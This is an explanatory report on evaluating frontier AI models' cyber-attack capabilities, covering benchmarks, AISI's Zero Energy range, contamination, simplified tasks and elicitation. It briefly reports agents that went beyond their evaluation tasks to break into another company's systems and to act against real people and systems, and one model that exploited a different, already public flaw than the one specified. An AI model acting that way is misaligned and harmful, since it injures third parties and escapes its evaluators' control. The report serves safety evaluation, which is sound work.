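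*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a newer open set with larger networks. It combines 15 real web applications, containing 110 flaws, with eight simulated company networks totalling 156 internal machines. It scores breaking into web applications separately from spreading through a network, so evaluators can see which part of an attack gives a model trouble. GPT-5.5, the best performer, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. Some networks contain decoy machines or security software. The models often set off the decoys, and their results varied from run to run.

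*CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, goes further in simulating an organisation. Irregular builds each scenario from decisions that attackers made in real incidents. A model may have to extract a password from a meeting recording or deceive a simulated employee. Besides success, Irregular records wrong turns, dead ends and failures to recover from mistakes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra across its ten scenarios.

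Designing a range is expensive, although AISI's figures show that a single run can cost less than $100. Someone has to set up the machines, services, accounts and sometimes simulated staff, and make sure that at least one route leads to the goal. Sets of ranges are therefore small, and one scenario can shift the average considerably. Ranges also leave out the full complexity of a working company and the reactions of its defenders. Irregular acknowledges that a simulation cannot reproduce these perfectly.

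No single task format covers every skill, and skills improve at different rates. Irregular also gave both OpenAI models short tasks in three areas. From Sol to Astra, average success rose from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws and from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, but only from 51% to 52% in evading detection.

### Real software and misleading difficulty labels

The most realistic tasks use current software and devices, with no planted flaw and no set route to the goal. In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a model might have to read messages on a real phone or run its own code on a database server. It proves success by retrieving a hidden value. The company also plants markers that reveal partial progress, such as an app with a unique name installed on a phone. If that name appears in the output of a model that should have access only to the browser, the model has probably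 reached information outside it.

This requires racks of devices, a way to reset them after each run, and experts to interpret unexpected results. The evaluators also have to report any new flaws to the software's makers. Individual runs can be long. In a separate test by OpenAI, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release, which had protections that the first version lacked. The format does not yet include tasks in which the model must avoid setting off alarms, which Irregular describes as a future addition.

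Because nobody knows the solution beforehand, nobody knows how difficult a task is either. Irregular predicts difficulty from features such as the programming language, how closely experts have already examined the code, and how many steps an attack would probably take. It then checks these predictions against what models achieve. In the comparison of Sol and Astra, which used 226 tasks, the success rates were:

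| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 tasks) | 0% | 0% |

If the difficulty labels had matched what the models found difficult, success rates would have fallen from easy to hard. Instead, Sol's rose slightly, and Astra did better on hard tasks than on medium ones. Chance could explain both increases. The three lower bands contain 219 tasks in total, and even if all of these were split equally between medium and hard, a nine-point gap would be within the range expected from chance at 95% confidence. But good labels should still have produced a clear fall, which Sol's results don't show.

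One possible reason is that the features Irregular uses, such as how readable the code is, matter more to people than to models. Another is that a supposedly easy target may have no usable flaw, since nobody planted one. Irregular recommends judging a model on the whole set rather than any single task.

The mismatch matters for screening because Goemans and colleagues assume in their safety case that a model that fails at easy attacks will also fail at hard ones. Sol failed 86% of the easy tasks but solved about one in six of the hard ones. The elite tasks give only limited reassurance because there are only seven. A model that could solve a third of such tasks would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

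### Contamination and saturation

Contamination is the presence of a test's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. It can make a test saturate early, because a model may score well by recalling solutions instead of working them out.

*ExploitBench* became saturated in less than four months. When Lee and Brumley published it in May 2026, the best model could exploit 18 of its 41 flaws to run its own code. In September, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reported scores of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt the test because of "contamination concerns", using 20 V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this version and Sol 5.5%, according to the announcement.

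At least one result supports the concern about contamination. OpenAI describes an original task in which Astra failed to exploit the specified flaw, then recalled a different flaw that was already public and exploited that instead. Lee and Brumley had guarded against simple copying by changing the layout of the program's memory between checks, so that addresses from a published exploit would not work, but a model could still recall a technique or another flaw.

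It would be wrong, however, to treat the whole 61-point drop as the effect of contamination, because the two versions differ in other ways:

| | Original version | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 older ones | 20 from June to August 2026 |
| Target | V8 on its own | V8 and official Chrome releases for Linux |
| Scoring | Combines five attempts, with credit for partial progress | Rate of running the attacker's own code |
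| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Partial credit cannot explain Astra's drop, because a score of 100% requires exploiting every flaw to run code. But it helps explain Sol's drop, because Sol could earn many points on the original version without finishing an exploit.

Combining attempts may matter more for Astra. On the original version, at least one success in five attempts earns full credit for a flaw. The 39.0% appears to be an average over repeated attempts or targets, because a simple count of solved flaws out of 20 would give a multiple of 5%. If Astra had a 39% chance of success in every attempt on every recent flaw, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts would be 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92%. If it instead succeeded every time on some flaws and never on the others, its score would stay at 39%. The same 39% average could therefore correspond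 to any score from 39% to about 92% under the original scoring.

The new tasks are probably harder too. A Chrome release has protections that V8 lacks on its own, and OpenAI says that some of the 20 flaws may not allow an attacker to run code. The test's 300-turn limit also lowered Sol's score, which rose to 11.5% with fewer limits.

The published figures do not show how much each cause contributed, but they do show that a perfect score on the original test was a poor guide to how reliably Astra could exploit a new flaw. Astra's skill does not come only from memory, since it discovered and used two zero-days while attempting the recent tasks. It also solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt on SRE-Bench, which uses 19 privately developed programs and requires models to work out how they function without seeing the source code.

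Recent tasks protect against contamination only for a while. Nearly half of Cybench's tasks came out after the training cutoffs of most models in the 2024 study, but later models may have been trained on all of them. OpenAI's rebuilt test will lose its protection in the same way.

Contamination usually makes a screening evaluation overestimate a model's capabilities, which is the safer error. But if the evaluation compares a new model with an older one, and only the older one had seen the tasks, the new model could score lower despite being more dangerous.

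Saturation is the greater problem for a screen, and it led OpenAI to retire its internal CTF set and another older benchmark. *ExploitGym* is not yet saturated. Astra solved 42.4% of a revised version with 869 tasks and no time limit, while the best model in May solved 17% of the original. The revised version also runs offline, a relevant precaution after agents running *ExploitGym* broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

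### Uses of a saturated test

A test that the strongest models have saturated can still show that a weaker model lacks the skills it measures. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Llama 4 Maverick solved only 7 of Cybench's 40 tasks with ten attempts at each. According to Irregular, saturated tests can also confirm that a model has reached a known level, measure specific skills and show whether a new version has lost an ability.

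Evaluators can also use tasks to measure efficiency. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses a 39-task edition of Cybench to compare security agents by cost as well as success. Two models that solve every task may differ greatly in cost, which matters if the fear is that AI will make attacks cheap enough to repeat many times.

### Open and private task sets

Keeping tasks private is the most direct protection against contamination. Irregular does not release its *CyScenarioBench* scenarios, and it builds them from scratch so that a model cannot recognise them from published puzzles. But outsiders then have to trust the company's account of what the tasks measure. Irregular's report on Astra, for instance, gives success rates by difficulty but not the number of tasks in the three lower bands, so readers cannot work out exactly how much chance might have affected the pattern. Axios reports that Irregular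 works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, which is another reason to want an independent check.

Outsiders can run open test sets themselves and find mistakes in them. Zhang and colleagues published Cybench partly because the capture-the-flag (CTF) sets that AISI and OpenAI used were closed, so others could not run them. When OpenAI used SEC-bench Pro, a public test of models' ability to find flaws, it discovered that the grading program could not always identify the cause of a crash, which limited the scores models could reach. OpenAI improved the grading and reported the problem to the test's maintainer.

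Publishing tasks makes contamination more likely, and the available remedies depend on users' honesty. The ExploitBench results page includes a request that users disclose any earlier exposure to the tasks or use of them in training, but a developer may not know everything in its training data.

A compromise is to publish the design and keep replacing the tasks. OpenAI's rebuilt test partly does this. It applies a public method to new flaws, but the company has kept the new version internal. Replacing tasks makes scores from different dates harder to compare, so Irregular fixes a dated version of *FrontierCyber* and compares only models it tests on that version at the same time. Even an unchanged set can become easier over time if someone publishes one of the flaws.

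## Making the task easier than a real attack

Whatever their format, evaluation tasks are usually easier than the attacks they represent. Evaluators make some simplifications deliberately, to save money, isolate one skill or make a failure more informative. They accept others because a realistic version would be too difficult or too dangerous to build. Each simplification removes an obstacle that a real attacker would face, which changes what a pass or a failure means.

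| Simplification | Obstacle it removes | What a pass leaves open | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows that a flaw exists | Working out whether there is anything to find | Whether the model can tell flawed code from sound code | It would probably miss the flaw in an ordinary search too |
| Evaluators supply the relevant code | Searching thousands of files | Whether the model would ever look in the right place | It cannot recognise the flaw even with the code in front of it |
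| The model starts inside the network | Getting past the outer defences | Whether it could break in by itself | It would get stuck even if someone else let it in |
| Designers plant a route to the goal | Finding a way through a network that may not have one | Whether it can attack a network that nobody weakened on purpose | It cannot follow a route that certainly exists |
| Defences are weak | Security software, restricted accounts and up-to-date programs | Whether it threatens well-protected organisations | It would struggle even against poorly protected ones |
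| Nobody responds | Defenders who disconnect machines or change passwords | Whether the attack would last long enough to succeed | It fails even when left undisturbed |
| Noise carries no penalty | The need to avoid setting off alarms | Whether it can work quietly | It fails even when free to try everything |

A pass under these easier conditions can still be worrying, because some real attackers face them too. Criminals can buy stolen passwords instead of breaking in, and many organisations have weak defences.

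An attacker can also try many targets. Suppose a model always completes a range from which the designers removed four obstacles, each of which would independently have stopped it half the time. Its chance of success in a real attack would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%, but if it attacked 50 similar companies, it would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Supplying the relevant code

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and presented several old flaws that the model had found in widely used software. This started a dispute over how much it matters who picks the code to examine. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort argued that much cheaper models could do a large part of the same analysis. Fort is the founder of AISLE, a company that runs an AI system for finding and repairing flaws. The argument suits AISLE's business, but the company published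 the models' full answers so that others could check them.

AISLE gave eight small or cheap models the function that contained a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, explained where the function's input came from and asked them to assess it. Each model answered a single request, without tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Results were mixed for a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. One model worked out the whole problem, another worked out part of it, and a third classified the code as secure.

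Readers objected that AISLE had done the hardest part for the models. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the models' task to finding a needle beside two pieces of straw rather than in a haystack.

Fort had already acknowledged that the results were an upper limit on what the models would achieve in an unguided search, and that some requests contained hints. In defence, Fort argued that a good scaffold also narrows the search before the model looks closely. Anthropic's own method, for example, had the model rank files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. But AISLE picked the function using knowledge of the answer, which a scaffold doesn't have.

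Another objection concerned false alarms. A reader gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE then retested its models on both the faulty and repaired versions. Six models completed three runs on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Three of the six reported a flaw in every run on both versions, so their reports could not be used to tell whether the code was safe.

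Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was right in every run. But three correct runs on the repaired FreeBSD function are weak evidence, because a model that wrongly flags one in five sound files would also get three in a row right about half the time. Such a model would produce about 7,000 false reports across the roughly 35,000 files in FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system. GPT-OSS-120b also reported a critical flaw in a different, harmless piece of code.

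AISLE responded with a scanner that searches a whole codebase without being told where to look. Fort explains in *System Over Model* that a cheap model first writes a short security briefing on each file, then looks for flaws in that file. The scanner reviews every suspected flaw several times, searching the rest of the code for evidence, before the same kind of model makes a final judgement.

AISLE tested this process on the 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, again using both the faulty and the repaired code. Three open-weight models took part in this test and the earlier one:

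| Model | Function only: found the flaw | Function only: cleared the repaired code | Whole file with review: found the flaw | Whole file with review: cleared the repaired code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

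With the whole file and repeated review, the models raised fewer false alarms but missed the flaw more often. The numbers are small, and the last column counts only false alarms about this flaw, so the scanner may have raised others.

AISLE then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 7.5 million lines, with GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model OpenAI offered. After ten hours, hundreds of findings had passed the scanner's own review. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, with help from coding assistants. Fort reports that "a number of these" were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed at least one. Model use for this scan and the related experiments cost less than $100.

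The experiment partly answers the objection by showing that a cheap model can find some real flaws in a large codebase without a person selecting the code. It does not show how many flaws the model misses. When AISLE tried the scanner on flaws its full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the scanner reliably detected only a handful. People also reviewed only the top 40 findings, so they would have missed any real flaw ranked lower. The $100 cost does not include the time they spent on the review.

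AISLE has since cited more than 200 publicly recorded flaws that it found with widely available models. This is good evidence that its full system, which combines models with expert knowledge, can find flaws, but weaker evidence of what those models can do alone.

Giving a model the relevant code is a reasonable way for a screening evaluation to rule out a skill. But a pass means almost nothing if all the code in the test is flawed, since a model could pass by reporting a flaw every time. AISLE's tests also did not require models to produce a working exploit, the skill that Fort thought set Mythos Preview apart from the cheaper models.

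### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's cyber ranges require the model to find flaws itself, but they simplify other parts of the attack. In The Last Ones, the 32-step range, the model starts with a connection to the company's network but no passwords. According to the news site The Decoder, it then has to find flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and reach a protected database.

The ranges have weak defences, and their designers planted a route to the goal. In *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*, the security company SpecterOps, which helped AISI build its ranges, describes scenarios with "known completion paths" based on attacks that its experts have carried out for clients. A known route guarantees that the task is possible and lets evaluators measure a model's progress along it. It also allows a model to succeed with techniques that security experts already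 use.

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. These are the results from that report and from later accounts:

| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | not given |
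| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 or 3 of 10, depending on the report | not given |

The two figures for Mythos Preview differ because AISI tested two versions of the model. The Decoder reports that the six successes came from a later checkpoint, a version saved later in development, which Anthropic also gave to its partners. With only ten runs, chance could explain some of the gap, but the later version also completed a range that the earlier one had failed to complete.

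The Decoder reported two successes for GPT-5.5, while Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported three. A difference of one success in ten would be unremarkable if AISI had simply repeated the test.

Readers who compare models therefore need to know which version of each model AISI tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who considered GPT-5.5 equal to Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. The earlier Mythos Preview version's results on The Last Ones fit that view, but the later version completed the attack at least twice as often as GPT-5.5.

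The earlier version failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before the equipment. The later version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the test range, The Last Ones, had no active defenders, lacked common security tools and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI also expected that such ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models, so it planned harder ranges.

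### Zero Energy

AISI published the first results from Zero Energy, its hardest range, on December 1, 2026. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it is meant to test whether a model can find and use a way through a network in which nobody planted one. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with help from SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the security design.

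*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the setup, drawing on AISI's technical report. The company has separate systems for office work, administration and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for sensitive administrative work and security software on individual machines. AISI gave the models a computer with network access but no company account. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems used for research.

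| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the goal | Planted | None planted |
| Defences | Weak | Many standard protections, including automated security software |
| People responding to the attack | None | None |
| Passwords at the start | None | None |
| Goal | Reach a protected database | Control the research systems |

AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

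| Model | Complete attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed for each run of The Last Ones in April. The harder range therefore did not require more text, although tokens from different models are not equivalent.

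News reports often emphasised a much shorter time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated cost of $50, but these figures are for the model's fastest run. A typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also cautions against comparing those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Building a secure network is a different job from attacking one, so the comparison doesn't show how fast a human attacker would be.

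Removing the planted route makes a pass more impressive but a failure harder to interpret. If all three models had failed, AISI could not have known whether they lacked the skill or the network had no usable way in. The Astra models' success showed that there was a way in that Sol had not found. AISI notes that Sol might still have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

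AISI says that the Astra models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test those hypotheses, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Those ranges may have been unable to reveal this ability, because a planted route based on familiar techniques gives a model little reason to do original research.

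Zero Energy is still easier than many real targets in several ways. It had automated security software, but no person or AI system investigated and responded to alerts. AISI also switched off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The absence of defenders may matter most, because a model that is good at attacking a network may still be poor at staying hidden. Irregular tests the two skills separately. AISI's result does not show whether either Astra model could stay hidden on a real network, keep its access or do lasting damage.

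### A head start that AISI did not intend

An error in the router's settings also made Zero Energy easier than AISI had planned. A model could disguise its connections as coming from inside the company, which let it reach protected internal services and the servers that manage accounts without first taking over the machines exposed to the outside. The models still had no passwords, but Thesis9 reports that AISI considers them to have started from "assumed compromise", as if they already had a foothold in the network.

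Because of this head start, the two Astra models did not show that they could get past the outer defences as AISI had designed them. The head start also makes Sol's failure somewhat more informative, because Sol failed despite having it.

AISI still concludes that the Astra models compromised a more secure network without human help, using routes that nobody had planted. It also says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish on a well-protected target.

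The evidence is strong for the part of that definition about new methods, because the models still had to get past well-protected internal services and did so through their own research. It is weaker for the part about an attack "from start to finish", because the error let them skip much of the beginning. The error was partly realistic, though, since network administrators also make mistakes and attackers look for them.

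AISI plans to test breaking into the network separately from moving around inside it. The next version of the range will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. If a model succeeds only from the foothold, the outer defences are the obstacle. If it succeeds from both, the router error probably made little difference to the first results.

### When a simplified task is harder

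Leaving something out of a test can also make it harder than a real attack, so that a capable model fails and appears safe.

An attacker can look up documentation and download tools online, but the models on Zero Energy had no internet access. AISI had previously given agents internet access in cyber evaluations to match what an attacker would have. In a small number of runs, agents went beyond their task and used it to act against real systems and people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its control of internet access before resuming most testing around the start of October. Offline testing is safer, but a model's failure offline is weaker evidence that it would also fail with internet access.

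Although AISLE's first experiment was easier than a real search in one respect, it was harder in another because the models could not run code to test and correct their ideas. Those that misjudged the OpenBSD flaw might have done better with a scaffold, and Fort expected tools to narrow the gap with Mythos Preview in writing exploits.

Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, employees or neglected old systems. This makes the task easier because the model has less to explore, but it also makes it harder because there are fewer possible ways in and nobody to trick into revealing a password. A model could fail on Zero Energy and still break into a larger company with the same security software through a careless employee or an old server without updates.

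AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning the models can do at least this much and probably more. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide might improve the results. Sol's failures are harder to interpret. Sol had an easier start than AISI intended, but it had no internet access and few weak points to look for, and its score of zero doesn't show which of these conditions affected it most.

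## Giving the model help during the test

Evaluators can also make a test easier without changing the task, by helping the model while it works. They may give it hints, better software, more tokens or extra attempts. They may also train it further, step in themselves or switch off its safeguards. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test set-up if it leaves out these details.

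Helping the model during a test makes the test more realistic if an attacker could give the same help. Leaving that help out makes the model look weaker than it would be in an attacker's hands. Help that an attacker could not give has the same effect as any other simplification of the task.

### Help that an attacker could also supply

| Help | Could a real attacker supply it? |
|---|---|
| Hints and subtasks | Only if the attacker already knows part of the solution |
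| Tools and scaffold | Yes, and many are free |
| Repeated attempts | Yes, if a failed attempt doesn't spoil the next one |
| Larger token budget | Yes, if the attacker can pay for it |
| Further training | Yes for an open-weight model; otherwise only as far as the developer allows |
| Human intervention | Yes, up to the attacker's own level of skill |
| Safeguards switched off | Yes for an open-weight model; otherwise the attacker has to get round them or steal the model |

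Whether repeated attempts are realistic depends on the target. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targets that an attacker can reset from targets that retain the effects of earlier attempts. An attacker studying a copy of a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like. A live login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, so the attacker has to prepare in advance and may get only one try. A score that counts the best of ten attempts is realistic for the copied program but too generous for the login page, unless the attacker can move on to similar targets.

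Attackers can also usually tell whether an attempt has worked, because they have either gained access or not. Extra attempts are therefore more useful in cyberattacks than in fields where an expert has to judge each answer.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model can refuse a test task that it is able to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes tests of "helpful-only" models, which lack these refusals, as one way to avoid underestimating the worst case. Measuring how hard it would be for an attacker to remove or bypass a model's safeguards requires a separate test.

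Evaluators also have to decide how much effort to put into helping the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which ties that effort to the resources of the attackers in the threat model. This is sensible, since a $100 test may be good evidence of what a lone amateur could do with the model but very weak evidence of what a state agency could do. However, the review notes that the policy does not specify what resources it assumes attackers have.

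### Hints and partial credit in Cybench

Hints are the least realistic kind of help, because they usually come from someone who knows the answer. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of hints in 2024 by running each of Cybench's 40 tasks in two ways. In the unguided version, the model received the task description and files and could take up to 15 steps. In the guided version, it answered a series of questions that led towards the solution, such as which file contained the login details, and gave the flag as its last answer. It had five steps and one answer for each question.

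These runs produced three scores. Two count the tasks in which the model found the flag, one without guidance and one with it. The third, partial credit, is the share of guiding questions the model answered correctly, averaged across tasks. Each model had one attempt per task.

| Model | Solved without guidance (of 40) | Solved with guidance (of 40) | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 | 43.9% |
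| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 5 | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 | 4 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 6 | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3 | 2 | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 | 8.2% |

Guidance raised the total number of tasks solved across all eight models only from 31 to 35. Four models solved more tasks with it, o1-preview solved the same number, and the other three each solved one fewer. A difference of one task in a single attempt could easily be due to chance. The step limits may also have offset some of the benefit, since a guided model had only five steps for the final question.

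Guidance had a more consistent effect when Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts at each task and counted the best. They tested each model with four scaffolds, and guidance raised the score in six of the eight combinations and made no difference in the other two. The largest rise was from four tasks solved to eight.

Partial credit shows how well a model handles the steps of a problem after someone else has identified them, not how far it would get alone. o1-preview had the highest partial credit, 46.8%, but found the flag in only four tasks. A model can also miss a step and still solve the task. In one run, GPT-4o failed to name the file that contained the flaw but still found the flag, and received four fifths of the credit. The step scores in *ExploitBench* and The Last Ones come closer to measuring independent progress, because the model gets no leading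 question before each step.

A model that solves few tasks but earns high partial credit may still be useful to a person who can break a problem down. But hints cannot make up for every missing skill. On Cybench's hardest task, the questions hinted at the right method, but no model could carry it out.

*RangeFactory* (2026) found something similar with newer models and longer attacks. It tested four models on simulated networks, with three levels of information about the task. The models performed similarly at the two lower levels, and all four did substantially better at the highest. Even then, the best model failed on nearly half of the networks.

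### How much help a failed model needed

Recording how much help a model needs to finish a task can distinguish between models that fail it on their own. One model might succeed if a person told it to abandon a dead end, while another might need an expert to write almost every command. Both score zero without help, but the first is much more worrying if the feared attacker is a person with moderate skills. This record can also show progress from one model to the next, even when both fail without help.

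*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from the non-profit Palisade Research, cites earlier 2024 work by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which found that a model could often produce the right next action but did not rank it first. A person able to recognise a good suggestion could turn some of those failures into successes, even if they could not have come up with it.

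The amount of help a model received is informative only if readers also know who gave it. An evaluator who knows the solution may unintentionally steer the model toward it, which a real attacker without that knowledge could not do. Counting interventions can also mislead, because telling the model to "try something else" reveals far less than telling it where the flaw is.

### Higher scores from the same models

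Evaluators under-elicit a model, or fail to draw out its best performance, when they give it too little of the help that attackers would give it. A well-known example is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks from a competition for secondary-school students. In 2023, its creators reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100. Phuong and colleagues later reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 tasks they used, and suggested that models had little ability to exploit flaws. By December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues had used AI models to solve 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%.

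The rise from 29% to 95% partly reflects a change of model, so it overstates the effect of better elicitation. The results for GPT-4o alone provide a fairer comparison:

| How Turtayev and colleagues used GPT-4o | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| Basic scaffold, up to 10 commands, one attempt | 26 |
| Basic scaffold, up to 10 commands, best of ten attempts | 43 |
| Improved scaffold and tools, up to 30 turns, best of five attempts | 79 |

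The same model solved three times as many tasks after the researchers made ordinary improvements to its setup, such as installing common tools, letting it see its full history and having it reason before each command. Using o1-preview for planning added the last two tasks. Removing any one improvement from the final version reduced the number of tasks solved by two to eight, so no single improvement explains the result.

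The final figure looks somewhat better than it is for two reasons. The researchers left out 15 of the 100 tasks, mostly because the agent could not reach the online resources they required. If all 15 counted as failures, the score would be 81%, much closer to the 72% that another team had reported on the full set. The models may also have seen some of the tasks in training. When Turtayev and colleagues told their agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of those seemed easy. Without those nine tasks, the final agent still solved at least 72 of the other 76. Simple recall of answers is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise, though this result doesn't rule out contamination.

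Turtayev and colleagues also cite Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws. The team improved the agent design and thereby raised scores on one part of a Meta security test from 5% to 100%, and on another from 24% to 76%.

Wei and colleagues then tested how much an attacker could improve an agent on a small budget. They limited themselves to eight hours on one high-end processor, which cost less than $36 to use, and took no help from people or stronger models. The agent used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, and attempted 36 tasks from InterCode-CTF. With up to 20 steps and one attempt per task, it solved 58% of them on average. The best method raised this rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%, or about eight more tasks.

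The headline figure compares one attempt with several, so it applies only where an attacker can start again. An agent could also be prepared in advance for a target that allows only one try, though this generally took more computing. Training the model on just 33 of its own successful runs improved its results on tasks it had not trained on. Longer training made its attempts less varied, which reduced the benefit of repeating them.

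Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators raise the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and that they show it has stopped. Evaluators often stopped earlier. US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested OpenAI's o1, which solved an average of 35% of Cybench tasks per attempt and 45% at least once in ten attempts. The institutes noted that they had spent far less than it would cost to have a person do the same work, so the results might understate the model's abilities.

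Some under-elicitation comes from technical faults. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the institutes adjusted their scaffolds to help it recover from errors. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that tool-use errors account for more than half of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. A single software fix may be enough for a model that fails this way to succeed, and an attacker would have good reason to make it.

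Better tools don't help every model equally. In Zhang and colleagues' three-attempt runs, a more flexible command line raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unguided score from seven tasks to eight but lowered GPT-4o's from seven to four. A scaffold tuned to one model can therefore distort comparisons with others. In an earlier joint test, US AISI and UK AISI tuned their agents to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They considered this a cautious way to test whether the new model was more dangerous than competing models, but warned that small differences between models might not be meaningful.

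### AISI's study of token budgets

InterCode-CTF is easy by current standards, so these studies did not show how much extra help would matter for stronger models and harder tasks. AISI and Irregular examined one kind of help, a larger token budget, and published their first results in March 2026 in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Runs this long exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, so AISI's scaffold condensed the earlier parts, and Irregular did something similar. Both older and newer models solved more tasks with larger budgets, and the newer ones gained more. Recent models productively used 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators usually allowed. Models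 solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) gives a fuller account. Its cyber data cover 71 CTF tasks and ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Each model made five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and was told whether it had succeeded. All ten were still improving when they reached the token limit.

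The test for "still improving" was lenient, though. McFadyen and colleagues required a gain equivalent to at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, measured over the last doubling, from 25 million to 50 million tokens. That is a gain of about 0.3 points, so with 355 attempts per model, two late successes would be enough. The finding therefore shows that 50 million tokens did not exhaust any model's ability, but it does not show that a larger budget would have improved results much further.

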